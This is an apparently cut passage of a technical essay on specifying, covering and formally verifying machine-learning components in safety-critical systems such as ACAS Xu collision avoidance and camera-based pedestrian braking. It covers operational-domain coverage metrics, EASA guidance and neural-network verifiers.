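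According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, the new difficulty in testing machine learning is that testers have to characterise proper behaviour across a potentially huge input domain, and it is unclear whether they can do so for every algorithm. *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems* describes a "semantic gap" between the symbols people usually use to write requirements, such as "pedestrian", and the statistical level at which a learned component works.

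Performance targets do not close this gap, because they limit the number of mistakes without stating which ones are acceptable.

ACAS Xu is in a much better position, because its lookup table and the rule "use the nearest entry" define an advisory for every encounter within the table's ranges. Engineers can compare the network's output with that advisory anywhere in those ranges, although some of the table's advisories may be wrong.

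### Can anyone specify "pedestrian"?

In everyday language, a pedestrian is a person on foot, but the concept is vague at the edges. A wheelchair user or someone pushing a bicycle should surely count, but a teenager on a skateboard is less clear. Developers can decide whom to include, and for an emergency brake they have little reason to leave any of these people out.

Describing a pedestrian in pixels is much harder. A formal specification of the network would need a property φ(x) that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian. If someone found a φ that a computer could evaluate quickly, the car could run it instead of the network. The difficulty affects any pedestrian detector, including one that programmers write by hand, and is a large part of the reason for using machine learning here. *Open issues of validating AI components* puts most major functions of a self-driving car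 in the same class, including perception, location services and path planning.

Some images do not contain enough information to determine the correct output. In thick fog, a coat hanging on a post and a person wearing that coat may produce the same pixels. A frozen network that works from single images has to give the same output for both, so it will be wrong in one of the two situations, however it was trained. A complete specification would have to include a response to ambiguity, such as slowing down until the view is clearer.

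One way around the problem is to specify how the car moves instead of how the network labels images. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, do this for an emergency brake. They start with a set S of states of the car and its surroundings that engineers know to be safe, and require that

EB(S) ⊆ S

Emergency braking from any state in S must leave the car in S. Engineers can state this condition exactly because speeds and distances are numbers. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and then slows by 8 metres per second every second. It covers 10 metres before the brakes act and another 25 while stopping, so the perception system must report a person standing in the road before the car is within 35 metres of them.

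However, engineers still need to define "pedestrian" to prevent false alarms. A car that braked for any object in its path would not need the definition, but it would brake at full power for a drifting plastic bag, even with a lorry close behind. To avoid this, the system has to tell people from bags, so engineers need to know which images show people.

Another approach is the "anti-spec", which states what must not happen. *Open issues of validating AI components* gives "avoid accidents" as the simplest version. IEEE 2846 gives a framework for the minimum assumptions a vehicle should make about how other road users may reasonably behave, including their speed, acceleration and manoeuvres. Developers can try to show that the car avoids a collision as long as the assumptions hold, but arguing that the assumptions are complete remains an open problem. Under Jaffe and Leveson's rule, a car that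 assumes pedestrians never run faster than 8 metres per second also needs a response to one who runs faster.

Koopman and Widen propose using a competent human driver as the standard. Courts have long experience of judging whether a driver behaved reasonably, so this standard would fill many gaps that engineers cannot fill in advance, but only case by case, after an accident. *Open issues of validating AI components* expresses doubt that anyone can turn it into an engineering specification, because "reasonable" driving is not well encoded even for people.

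These approaches can define the duties of the car, or of the company behind it, much more precisely. But none of them defines the right output for every image, so a camera network's specification will probably remain incomplete.

### What completeness would require

Let A(x) be the set of acceptable responses to situation x. A logically complete component would have to meet five requirements:

1. The domain D has a boundary, and there is a way to tell whether a situation lies inside it.
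2. Every situation in D has a defined acceptable response, so A(x) is never empty.
3. There is evidence that the component gives an acceptable response throughout D, so N(x) belongs to A(x) for every x in D.
4. The outputs are consistent. The same situation leads to the same response, and a trivial difference such as camera noise does not change it.
5. The system recognises situations outside D and responds safely to them.

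| Requirement | Collision-avoidance network | Pedestrian brake |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain | Seven inputs with stated ranges | A description in words, such as "country roads" |
| Response defined throughout | Yes, by the table | Only for the system as a whole and for labelled images |
| Evidence that the component gives it | Comparison with every table entry | Success rates on samples |
| Consistent outputs | Frozen weights, but some extra reversals of turning advice | Frozen weights, but a person may vanish from one frame to the next |
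| Recognition of outside situations | A range check on each input | A check for unusual images, which can be wrong |

Even the ACAS Xu network does not meet the third requirement if the table's advisory is the only acceptable response, because the network sometimes gives a different one. Many of those differences may be harmless. When two advisories have nearly equal scores, engineers could reasonably accept either, which would enlarge A(x) and remove some of the apparent errors. They would have to decide beforehand how close the scores must be, because otherwise they could excuse any mistake after the fact.

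For the brake, the first problem is defining the domain. Rueß and Burton explain that many automated systems work in an open context, an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to define the desired behaviour under all conditions. New conditions can also appear inside a boundary that looked fixed. A list of city road users from 2015 would probably have omitted rented electric scooters, which arrived on the same streets a few years later.

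Software can also be used outside its intended domain without anyone noticing. According to Jaffe and Leveson, Britain reused American air traffic control software whose designers had not accounted for zero longitude. Nobody discovered until after installation that the computer folded its map of Britain in two at the Greenwich meridian. The longitudes were valid numbers, so a check for missing or corrupted input would not have caught the problem.

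### Ricque's two conditions

Some safety engineers regard such gaps as a reason not to let a learned component work unsupervised. Bertrand Ricque, a safety standardisation expert at the French aerospace company Safran, made this argument on a mailing list in an exchange with the engineer Les Chambers, preserved in Chambers's *AI and the virtuous test Oracle* (2023). Ricque holds that current safety practice rests on one of two conditions:

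- Engineers can exhaustively define all the system states that lead to the identified losses, and can keep the probability of those states below a tolerable level. This permits fully autonomous functions, such as emergency shutdown in a chemical plant.
- A human controls the system and can perceive the situation, interpret it and overrule the system's decisions.

Ricque argues that learned components fail the first condition because the operating domain is practically infinite and any training set is finite, so the share of the domain in the training data is zero. An unsupervised learned component also fails the second condition. Ricque says that anything that breaks the exhaustive link between losses and system states, not only AI, has the same effect.

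The calculation of the share would also imply that the brake's decision table is incomplete, because time to collision can take infinitely many values in principle. Yet two rows, "below 4 seconds" and "4 seconds or more", cover all of them. An infinite domain is manageable when engineers can divide it into finitely many cases and show that the system behaves acceptably throughout each one. They can do this for the decision table, but they do not know how to do it for all images of pedestrians, because two images that look alike to a person may lead to different outputs. Ricque's conclusion about cameras therefore still holds, but for a different reason, and it does not automatically apply to ACAS Xu.

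The second condition helps explain why removing the driver is such a large step. With a driver present, the decision table has an unwritten last row that leaves any other situation to the human. Row 4 of the repaired table relies on this when it warns the driver and switches the brake off. Without a driver, the developers have to replace that response and write down what the car should do in any other situation.

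Chambers accepts that nobody can identify every dangerous situation, but argues that engineers can identify and deal with the most probable ones. In the 1970s, Chambers worked with computer-controlled chemical reactors that had separate "abort" software. A safety authority wrote this software to recognise well-established dangerous states and move the reactor to a safe state, usually by shutting it down. The abort software overrode the control software, which another team had written. This worked well partly because engineers can recognise a dangerous state without knowing its cause. A reactor that is too hot needs to shut down, whatever went wrong. A car has fewer such signals, and stopping on a motorway is not always safe.

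Ricque also considered error rates, not just exhaustive definition. Ricque had seen no automotive performance better than about 3.3 errors per 1,000, and suggested waiting for error rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million on test datasets before discussing whether they were acceptable.

### Carchidi's demand for guarantees

Carchidi, writing for the New Lines Institute, a policy research organisation in Washington, asks for "performance guarantees". A system provides them if it is reliable enough to do its intended job in real conditions without regular human intervention. At a minimum, its outputs must be accurate, and the same input must always give the same output.

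Most of Carchidi's evidence concerns language models from 2022 to 2025. Researchers at Arizona State University tested models on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, solved 97.8 per cent of the standard puzzles but only 23.63 per cent of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all of them. In another study, GPT-4o's accuracy on a common knowledge test varied by 45.6 per cent depending on which single character separated the example questions.

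Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date. Carchidi's report also cites a March 2025 study of flawed proofs that models wrote for that year's US mathematical olympiad. By July, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Carchidi replies that a test of six problems in a relatively closed domain is weak evidence of reliability in more complex conditions.

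Carchidi's main claim is that better scores do not amount to a guarantee, and better scores alone cannot refute it. Mathematics offers some support for this claim. People can rely on an AI-generated proof once a proof checker has verified every step, however often the model makes mistakes elsewhere. The guarantee comes from the checker, and no equivalent checker exists for a box drawn around a pedestrian. The planner Fast Downward can likewise guarantee its answers because Blocksworld has a complete specification of the blocks and the legal moves. Carchidi accepts that such systems fail outside the knowledge people have given them.

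The consistency requirement matters less for perception networks because a camera on the road almost never records exactly the same image twice. It is more important that the network respond consistently to nearly identical images, and freezing its weights does not ensure this.

Carchidi also considers the objection that machine learning will always make errors and that engineers should isolate it from the rest of the system. Carchidi replies that an error-prone part threatens the whole system, and that isolating it enough to make it harmless removes most of the benefit. This reply overlooks designs between those extremes. Pai's taxiing system, for example, combines several images, so it can tolerate misses in single images as long as the misses do not occur together. Waymo's record is also evidence against the broader claim that nobody can trust the most capable models to operate safely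 without supervision. Its cars depend on learned components that nobody has shown to be complete, and the cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have.

### ISO 21448 and tolerable gaps

The risk-based reply to Ricque and Carchidi is that no system is perfectly safe, so safety cannot depend on having no gaps. The National Academies committee calls it a misconception that systems are simply either safe or unsafe.

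ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, applies this reasoning to situations that a system cannot handle. Older functional safety standards concentrate on faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers the risks that arise when everything works as intended but the car meets a situation beyond its capabilities, or when someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way. The poster on the bus is an example, since the camera and the network may both be free of faults.

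The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests, and deal with those they find. The aim is to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios until the residual risk is acceptable, but the standard does not require developers to eliminate them all.

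This approach still requires engineers to list every potential harm. The National Academies committee describes the heart of safety engineering as identifying all potential harms "exhaustively", then assessing how severe and probable each one is. Harms are much easier to list than situations. For the pedestrian brake, Borg and colleagues named two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking unnecessarily. It is hard to think of many more, but the situations that could lead to either are too many to list. Engineers can therefore aim for a complete list of harms and use statistics for the situations, which comes close to Ricque's first condition.

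Jaffe and Leveson took a similar view of their definition in 1989, distinguishing completeness from sufficiency and accepting that absolute completeness may be unnecessary or too expensive for some applications. But they wanted engineers to know what a full specification would contain before deciding what to leave out. For a neural network that processes camera images, nobody can list what has been left out, so developers have to estimate the risk from those omissions.

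Suppose a car meets a situation with no defined response once every million kilometres, and 1 in 100 of these situations ends in an injury. That makes one injury per 100 million kilometres, which a regulator might accept. By the 3/n bound, showing this from injury counts alone would take about 300 million kilometres without an injury. Unforeseen situations are more common than the injuries they cause, so developers can measure how often they occur much sooner, provided they are detected. The 1 in 100 is harder to establish because it depends on how the car responds to situations that nobody has thought of.

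## How can one show that the operating conditions are covered?

Developers can make unforeseen situations rarer by dividing the operating conditions into a finite list and checking that their tests cover every item. This works much better for the few numeric inputs of a collision-avoidance network than for camera images.

### From a phrase to a list of parameters

An operational design domain often starts as a phrase, such as "country roads". Engineers have to turn the phrase into parameters with ranges before they can compare test data with it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides this description into a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy lists the parameters, such as a car's speed, and their ranges. The ontology describes how the parameters depend on each other. For example, a faster car cannot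 turn as tightly. Many ranges are obvious, but some dependencies, such as those involving the weather, are almost impossible to write down in advance.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks for one description of the whole system's operating conditions and another for the learned component. (EASA has since proposed a third issue of the paper.) The component's description can include conditions that matter only to its sensors, such as blur from a vibrating camera. Its ranges may be narrower than the system's, for example if the network performs poorly in heavy rain. Occasionally they are wider, because wider ranges can improve the network's performance. Experts then review the parameters, ranges and dependencies. In *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, Werner (2025) proposes writing both descriptions as tables, based on the standard ISO 34503,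 and working out the component's entries from what the system can perceive.

A list for the pedestrian brake might have 12 parameters: daylight, rain, fog, road curvature, gradient, the car's speed, the pedestrian's distance, walking speed, direction, height and clothing brightness, and how much of the pedestrian is hidden by obstacles. Engineers then divide each parameter's range into bins. For example, a distance of 0 to 100 metres could be divided into five bins of 20 metres.

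### When experts cannot write the list

Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded situation xᵢ becomes an anchor point. A new situation x has an affinity to that anchor, which is 1 at the anchor itself and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

Σᵢ controls how quickly the affinity falls. The method calculates it from the distance to the nearest other anchor, so anchors in well-recorded regions reach further than isolated ones. It then combines all the affinities:

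α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two anchors give a situation affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The situation belongs to the domain if this value reaches a threshold. Developers use held-back records to set the threshold so that it excludes, for example, no more than 10 per cent of valid situations. If they also have examples from outside the domain, the method shrinks the most influential anchors until those examples score below a fixed limit.

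The researchers tried this on simplified vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance systems whose domains they already knew. More than 99 per cent of the test points the method accepted were inside the known domain. But with the 10 per cent threshold, it accepted only 59 per cent of the valid points for the vertical system and 46 per cent for the horizontal one, because the recordings contained no data from large parts of the domain.

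A simpler approach is to draw a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data. In a test with a deliberately excluded region, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent after the researchers supplied examples from the region.

A domain derived from recordings includes any dangerous conditions that were recorded and excludes safe conditions that were not. Using this method to show coverage is also circular, since data will almost automatically cover a domain drawn around them. Developers still need separate evidence that the recordings include the conditions of use. Christensen and colleagues offer the method as a supplement to expert knowledge, not a replacement.

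### Why coverage has two parts

EASA expects the test data to cover the whole domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Data are representative if they follow the distribution the component will meet in use. If 3 per cent of real encounters happen in fog, about 3 per cent of the test encounters should too. Data are complete if they include every relevant combination of conditions, however rare.

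Testers need representative data to estimate a failure rate, because the 3/n bound assumes that they drew their tests from the conditions of use. They also need complete data, because a representative sample usually contains no examples of very rare conditions, and a component could fail in all those conditions without affecting the estimate.

Covering rare conditions can conflict with representing how often they occur. Suppose 1 in 100,000 encounters involves a pedestrian in fog at night, and the test set has 10,000 encounters. A representative set would probably include no such encounter. If the developers add 300 of them, enough for a rough estimate of performance in those conditions, these encounters make up 2.9 per cent of the set, about 2,900 times their real share. The overall failure rate in this set would then be a poor estimate of the rate on real roads.

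Developers can keep two separate test sets, or weight each result by how often its conditions occur. Both approaches require knowing the real frequencies. EASA calls the lack of reliable information about these frequencies a major difficulty, and expects each assessment to need extensive expert judgement. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, adds that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet such objectives.

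### Pairs, triples and everything

To assess completeness, EASA suggests dividing the range of each parameter in the domain into bins and counting the data points in each combination of bins. With 12 parameters and 5 bins each, there are 5¹² = 244,140,625 combinations. At one test per second, testing each combination once would take nearly eight years.

Pairwise coverage is a much weaker aim. It requires only that every pair of values from two different parameters appear together in at least one test. There are 66 ways to choose two parameters out of 12, and each choice has 5 × 5 pairs of values, which makes 1,650 pairs. A single test sets all 12 parameters, so it covers 66 pairs at once. The same calculation works for triples and larger groups:

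| Parameters combined | Combinations to cover | Covered by one test | Fewest tests conceivable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,650 | 66 | 25 |
| 3 | 27,500 | 220 | 125 |
| 4 | 309,375 | 495 | 625 |
| 12 | 244,140,625 | 1 | 244,140,625 |

The last column assumes that no two tests cover the same combination. Some overlap is unavoidable with 12 parameters, so covering all the pairs takes a few dozen tests instead of 25.

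Pairwise tests can miss any failure that needs three conditions at once. Suppose the network overlooks pedestrians only when they wear dark clothing at dusk in thick fog. The tests will include each pair of these conditions but may never include all three together, so the network could pass every test. A set of 40 tests covers at most 8,800 of the 27,500 triples, leaving out at least two thirds. Tests that cover every triple likewise leave out most groups of four.

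This kind of testing relies on most failures involving only a few parameters. That is plausible for hand-written code, where faulty code often runs only under a condition such as "if dark and foggy". There is less reason to expect this of a neural network, because it mixes all its inputs in every layer.

EASA asks developers to evaluate the trained model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". This is feasible even when there are many parameters, but it leaves many combinations untested.

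### Reducing the number of combinations

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, interpret completeness more strictly. They require at least one test in every relevant combination of bins, and try to make this affordable by first removing the combinations that do not matter. Their method has five steps:

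1. Group parameters that describe similar conditions. For the brake, rain and fog could become a single "visibility" parameter, which would reduce the 244,140,625 combinations to 48,828,125. Developers then have to check that the grouping hides no important difference, such as raindrops on the lens.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies follow exactly from physics, while others are statistical and have to come from data.
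3. Remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. Developers may also remove very improbable ones, but only if the certification authority agrees.
4. Divide each parameter into bins, using finer bins where small differences have more effect on safety.
5. Compare the bins with the existing tests, list the empty combinations and create new tests to fill them.

The researchers applied this to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend. They divided the altitude difference between the two aircraft into 100 bins, each aircraft's climb rate into 32, the time to closest approach into 60 and the previous advisory into 9. This gives 55,296,000 combinations.

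They then reduced two of the inputs to a single bin each. In their simulations, the other aircraft always flew level, so its climb rate never varied. They left out the previous advisory because it keeps the system's advice consistent over time and does not describe where the aircraft are. After these reductions, 192,000 combinations remained.

Next, they removed altitude differences too large to close in the time available. The pilot's aircraft climbs or descends by at most 3,200 feet per minute, and a near mid-air collision requires a gap of less than 100 feet. With τ minutes left, the largest difference that still matters is

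h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 × τ) feet

Ten seconds before the closest approach, this distance is 633 feet, so an aircraft 1,000 feet above needs no test. A second rule removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Together, the two rules reduced the number of combinations by 60.2 per cent, to 76,416.

The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but these filled only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62 per cent. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so a low figure was likely, but it still shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its variety. Developers can use the list of 74,415 empty combinations to plan new tests.

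Stefani and colleagues maintain that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but this is doubtful for two of the cuts. One removes the previous advisory, an input that can change the system's advice. Without it, testers cannot detect reversals of advice like those of the ACAS Xu networks.

The rule about aircraft that are moving apart assumes that they will continue to do so, although the network's advice can change their course. If the pilot's aircraft is 200 feet below the other and descending, a mistaken advisory to climb could lead to a collision. The altitude rule allows for such a change because it uses the fastest possible climb, but the rule about separating aircraft, which covers about half of all the combinations, uses only their current direction.

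Pairwise coverage would let developers keep all five inputs. Counted as before, VerticalCAS has 19,280 pairs of values, and covering them would take at least 6,000 tests because altitude and time alone form 6,000 pairs. A developer could combine the approaches by testing every combination of the three inputs that describe the encounter, and every pair of values that involves either of the other two inputs.

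The method has not yet been tested on a long list of parameters. VerticalCAS has so few that the researchers skipped the grouping step, and they say the main next task is to apply the method to a larger domain. If grouping left the pedestrian brake with 48.8 million combinations, and further rules removed 60 per cent of them, as they did for VerticalCAS, 19.5 million would remain.

### The two-step loop

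*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, August 2026) combines this completeness check with one for representativeness. Developers first compare the distribution of each parameter in the data with a target distribution. If the two differ too much, they add data and repeat the comparison. They check the combinations of parameters only after every parameter passes. If any combinations are missing, they add data and return to the start.

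The researchers check representativeness before completeness because adding data to correct a distribution changes the mix of combinations, which would invalidate an earlier completeness check. However, adding data does not remove existing tests from any combination, so a dataset that has passed the completeness check will still pass it. Filling rare combinations causes a more serious problem because it distorts the distribution. The loop detects this distortion by returning to the first step, but developers could end up alternating between the two steps unless they weight the data or keep two test sets.

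To choose a target distribution, developers should use real operational data if they have any. Failing that, they turn to reference simulations, then to assumptions based on physics, and finally to expert knowledge. They then check that every bin of the parameter contains data, and measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the target share of bin x and Q(x) is its share in the data. If half of all encounters should take place at night but only 10 per cent of those in the data do, D is 0.51. If 40 per cent do, D is 0.02. The researchers suggest treating values below 0.15 as good and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, though no regulator has set such limits.

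They had also considered the chi-squared test, which EASA mentions as an option, but it proved useless for large datasets. With 2 million rows, it would reject a dataset with 50.2 per cent night encounters instead of 50. It even rejected the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. They therefore converted the chi-squared statistic into a second measure, Cramér's V, which does not grow with the number of rows:

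V = √(χ² / n)

They applied the first step to simulation data for a vertical and a horizontal collision-avoidance system:

| System | Parameter | Bins with data | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Altitude difference | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.168 |
| Vertical | Own climb rate | 64.35% | 1.55 | 0.236 |
| Vertical | Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Horizontal | Distance | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
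| Horizontal | Bearing | 99.41% | 1.12 | 0.278 |
| Horizontal | Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 | 0.556 |
| Horizontal | Other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| Horizontal | Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Four of the eight parameters pass. The altitude difference shows why filling bins is not enough. The data reach nearly 90 per cent of its bins but are concentrated within 500 feet of the other aircraft, while the target distribution extends to 2,800 feet. The researchers concede that the target may be partly wrong, because they assumed a broad normal distribution, whereas realistic encounters tend to involve small altitude differences.

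By the paper's limits, the altitude difference is "good" on V but fails on D. The paper attributes this to D's sensitivity to empty bins, but some of its V values do not fit the formula. For the horizontal distance, a D of 0.024 should correspond to a V of roughly 0.2, ten times the published value. If the V for the altitude difference is too small by a similar factor, the altitude difference fails on both measures.

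Because half the parameters fail the first step, the loop returns to data collection before combinations are checked, so this study does not yet show a dataset that passes both steps. A dataset that passes both could still have the wrong mix of combinations. Suppose fog and night each have the right share of the data, but only one foggy image was taken at night. Each parameter passes the first step, and that single image satisfies the second. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that they do not assess how often conditions occur together.

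### What a filled bin can hide

One combination of bins in the VerticalCAS study spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of climb rate and one second of time. The network could give the right advisory at the tested point and a wrong one elsewhere in the same combination. If it failed in 1 per cent of that space, a test at one random point would have a 99 per cent chance of missing the failure.

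By the 3/n bound, testers need about 300 tests without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate within one combination is below 1 per cent. Covering all 76,416 combinations would take 23 million tests. A computer can easily run a small network that many times, and a lookup table could supply the right answers. For the pedestrian brake's 244 million combinations, the same standard would require 73 billion labelled images.

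Stefani and colleagues agree that a filled bin shows only that someone tested the region, not that the model behaves correctly there. They cite a model from software testing in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Filling a bin meets only the first condition. As a next step, they suggest deliberately introducing faults to see whether each region's tests detect them.

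### Conditions missing from the list

A coverage figure also leaves out parameters that nobody listed. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of how much such omissions matter for driving. It describes 251,624 moments of recorded driving in Boston and Singapore as graphs of lanes, crossings, vehicles and other objects. It then searches the graphs for nine patterns, such as "approaches pedestrian crossing" or "enters roundabout", and counts how often each combination occurs.

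About 2 per cent of the Boston scenes and 3 per cent of the Singapore scenes matched none of the nine patterns. In one of them, the car seems to have been in a car park. The unmatched scenes give developers a rough count of what their list misses, but the count is too low because a scene can match a pattern and still contain something important that the list omits. For example, the graphs did not include traffic lights, so a junction with a broken light would have counted as a junction.

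Braat and colleagues also tested whether coverage predicts performance. They trained a network to plan a car's path on the Singapore data and ran it on the Boston data. Each Boston scene received a competence score, which was high if similar scenes were common in the training data and the scene was simple:

competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

The planner made smaller errors in scenes with higher scores, but the correlation was only about −0.1, so the score accounted for roughly 1 per cent of the variation in the errors. The researchers give two explanations. A network can handle an unfamiliar scene correctly, for example by staying stopped behind another car, and the graphs may leave out conditions that affect performance. They propose adding more patterns and following scenes over time. That may help, but adding patterns also creates more combinations to cover.

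### More variation than any list

The problem of missing parameters is much worse with images. Two photographs can fall into the same bin for all 12 of the brake's parameters and still differ in almost every pixel. For example, one might show a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a white wall, and the other the same pedestrian in front of a dark hedge. Developers could add contrast with the background as a thirteenth parameter, but then they would also have to consider the background's texture, reflections, shadows and posters of people. EASA accepts that nobody can codify every possible background.

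For a camera, a coverage check is most useful when it finds missing data. If the bin for children at dusk is empty, developers know which images to collect. A full bin is weaker evidence of coverage, because all its images may show children in front of white walls.

EASA suggests supplementing the list with methods that work on the images themselves. One is a function that estimates the probability that a whole dataset comes from the intended distribution. It should give a high probability to datasets from that distribution and a low one to others, and developers can check this without labelling any images. However, they still need a collection of images that they already know to be representative. If that collection contains no dark coats against dark hedges, the function has no basis for detecting that the test data lacks them too.

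Stefani and colleagues point to another gap, between the listed conditions and the features the network computes from its inputs. The network can compute nearly the same features for very different situations, or very different features for similar ones, so tests spread evenly over the conditions may exercise the network unevenly. They recommend also measuring how well the tests cover the features, but the coverage measures researchers have tried inside networks have not reliably tracked faults.

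## When can a network be proved correct for every input?

Testing one input is enough to mark a bin of inputs as covered, but the network may still be wrong on a nearby input in the same bin. A proof can cover every input in the bin. For networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, software can now produce such proofs in seconds, as long as engineers have stated a property to prove. For networks that process images, most available proofs cover only images almost identical to ones the developers already have.

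### The verification problem

A verification question consists of a network N, a set X of inputs, and a property P that relates inputs to outputs. The verifier has to determine whether

for every x in X: P(x, N(x)) holds

Researchers compare their tools on such questions every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The questions include properties of 45 small ACAS Xu networks, in which the advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

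For a property of this kind, let X contain every encounter in which the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3 degrees of straight ahead, and flying towards one's own aircraft. The network should never answer "clear of conflict" in such an encounter, so at least one of the four turns must have a lower score:

for every x in X: min(N_weak left(x), N_weak right(x), N_strong left(x), N_strong right(x)) < N_clear(x)

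Distance and bearing vary continuously, so testers could try encounters from X forever without establishing the property.

For a camera network, the usual property is the local robustness defined earlier. If x₀ is an image in which the network correctly finds a pedestrian, and ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel value, the property is:

for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i: N_pedestrian(x) > N_no pedestrian(x)

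A common choice for ε is 1/255, or one step of brightness. Even that allows about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ versions of a 32-by-32-pixel colour image.

Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an input in X that violates P. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A sound verifier never declares a property true when it is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, settles every question of its kind and never ends in "unknown". A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the difference. Writing ReLU(z) for max(0, z), let

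y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

where x runs from 0 to 1. The property to prove is y ≤ 0.6.

The simplest sound method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take:

- ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
- ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
- y therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

The upper limit is above 0.6, so the verifier returns "unknown". The limit is valid but too loose, because it combines ReLU(x) = 1, which requires x to be 1, with ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0, which requires x to be 0.5 or less.

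A better verifier splits the range at x = 0.5, where the second neuron switches on, and keeps the formulas instead of replacing them with numbers. From 0 to 0.5 the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. From 0.5 to 1 both neurons are active, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Since y never exceeds 0.5, the property holds.

Splitting without the formulas also works here, but takes more pieces. On a piece of width w in the upper half, interval arithmetic gives a limit of 0.5 + w, so five pieces of width 0.1 are just narrow enough. The stricter property y ≤ 0.5 is also true, but no width is narrow enough to prove it. Interval arithmetic, though sound, is therefore incomplete even with unlimited splitting.

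### How verifiers search

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was the first constraint solver designed for deep neural networks. It treats a network as a set of linear equations plus a condition for each neuron, which must output 0 if its sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Reluplex first solves the linear equations while ignoring these conditions. It then repairs the neurons that violate them, and splits a neuron into its two cases only if the repairs keep failing. When a newer tool, NeuralSAT, finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it also records that combination so that it can skip every other case containing it.

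Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. In the example, let z = x − 0.5 be the input of the second neuron and h its output. Four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 0.5a, h ≤ z + 0.5(1 − a)

If a is 0, they force h to be 0, and if a is 1, they force h to equal z. A general optimisation program can then search for the largest possible y. This works best on small networks, because every undecided neuron adds another variable.

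The leading tools rely mainly on bound propagation, which replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz. In the example this gives

y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. With α = 0 the limit is 1, as before. With α = 0.8 it is 0.6, which proves the property without splitting, and with α = 1 it is 0.5. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts millions of such slopes on a graphics processor, using the same kind of gradient calculation used to train networks.

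In larger networks, straight-line bounds alone are often too loose. Verifiers then use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem in two, calculates new bounds for each half, and continues until it has proved every piece or found a counterexample. For a network with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu's, it makes sense to split the range of an input. For image networks, most tools split the problem by whether an individual neuron is active or inactive.

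A neuron whose sum has the same sign throughout X needs no split, so the difficulty of a proof can depend more on the number of undecided neurons than on the size of the network. The Relusplitter benchmark makes the same property harder to prove by rewriting networks to have more undecided neurons while computing exactly the same function.

### Why some questions stay hard

In the worst case, splitting 300 neurons produces 2³⁰⁰ cases. Better methods avoid most of these, but probably no method can do so for every network, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known method that is fast in every case.

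A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", where each letter stands for true or false. The task is to choose values that make every clause true. To turn this into a verification question, let each letter be a network input between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning true, and give each clause a neuron:

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

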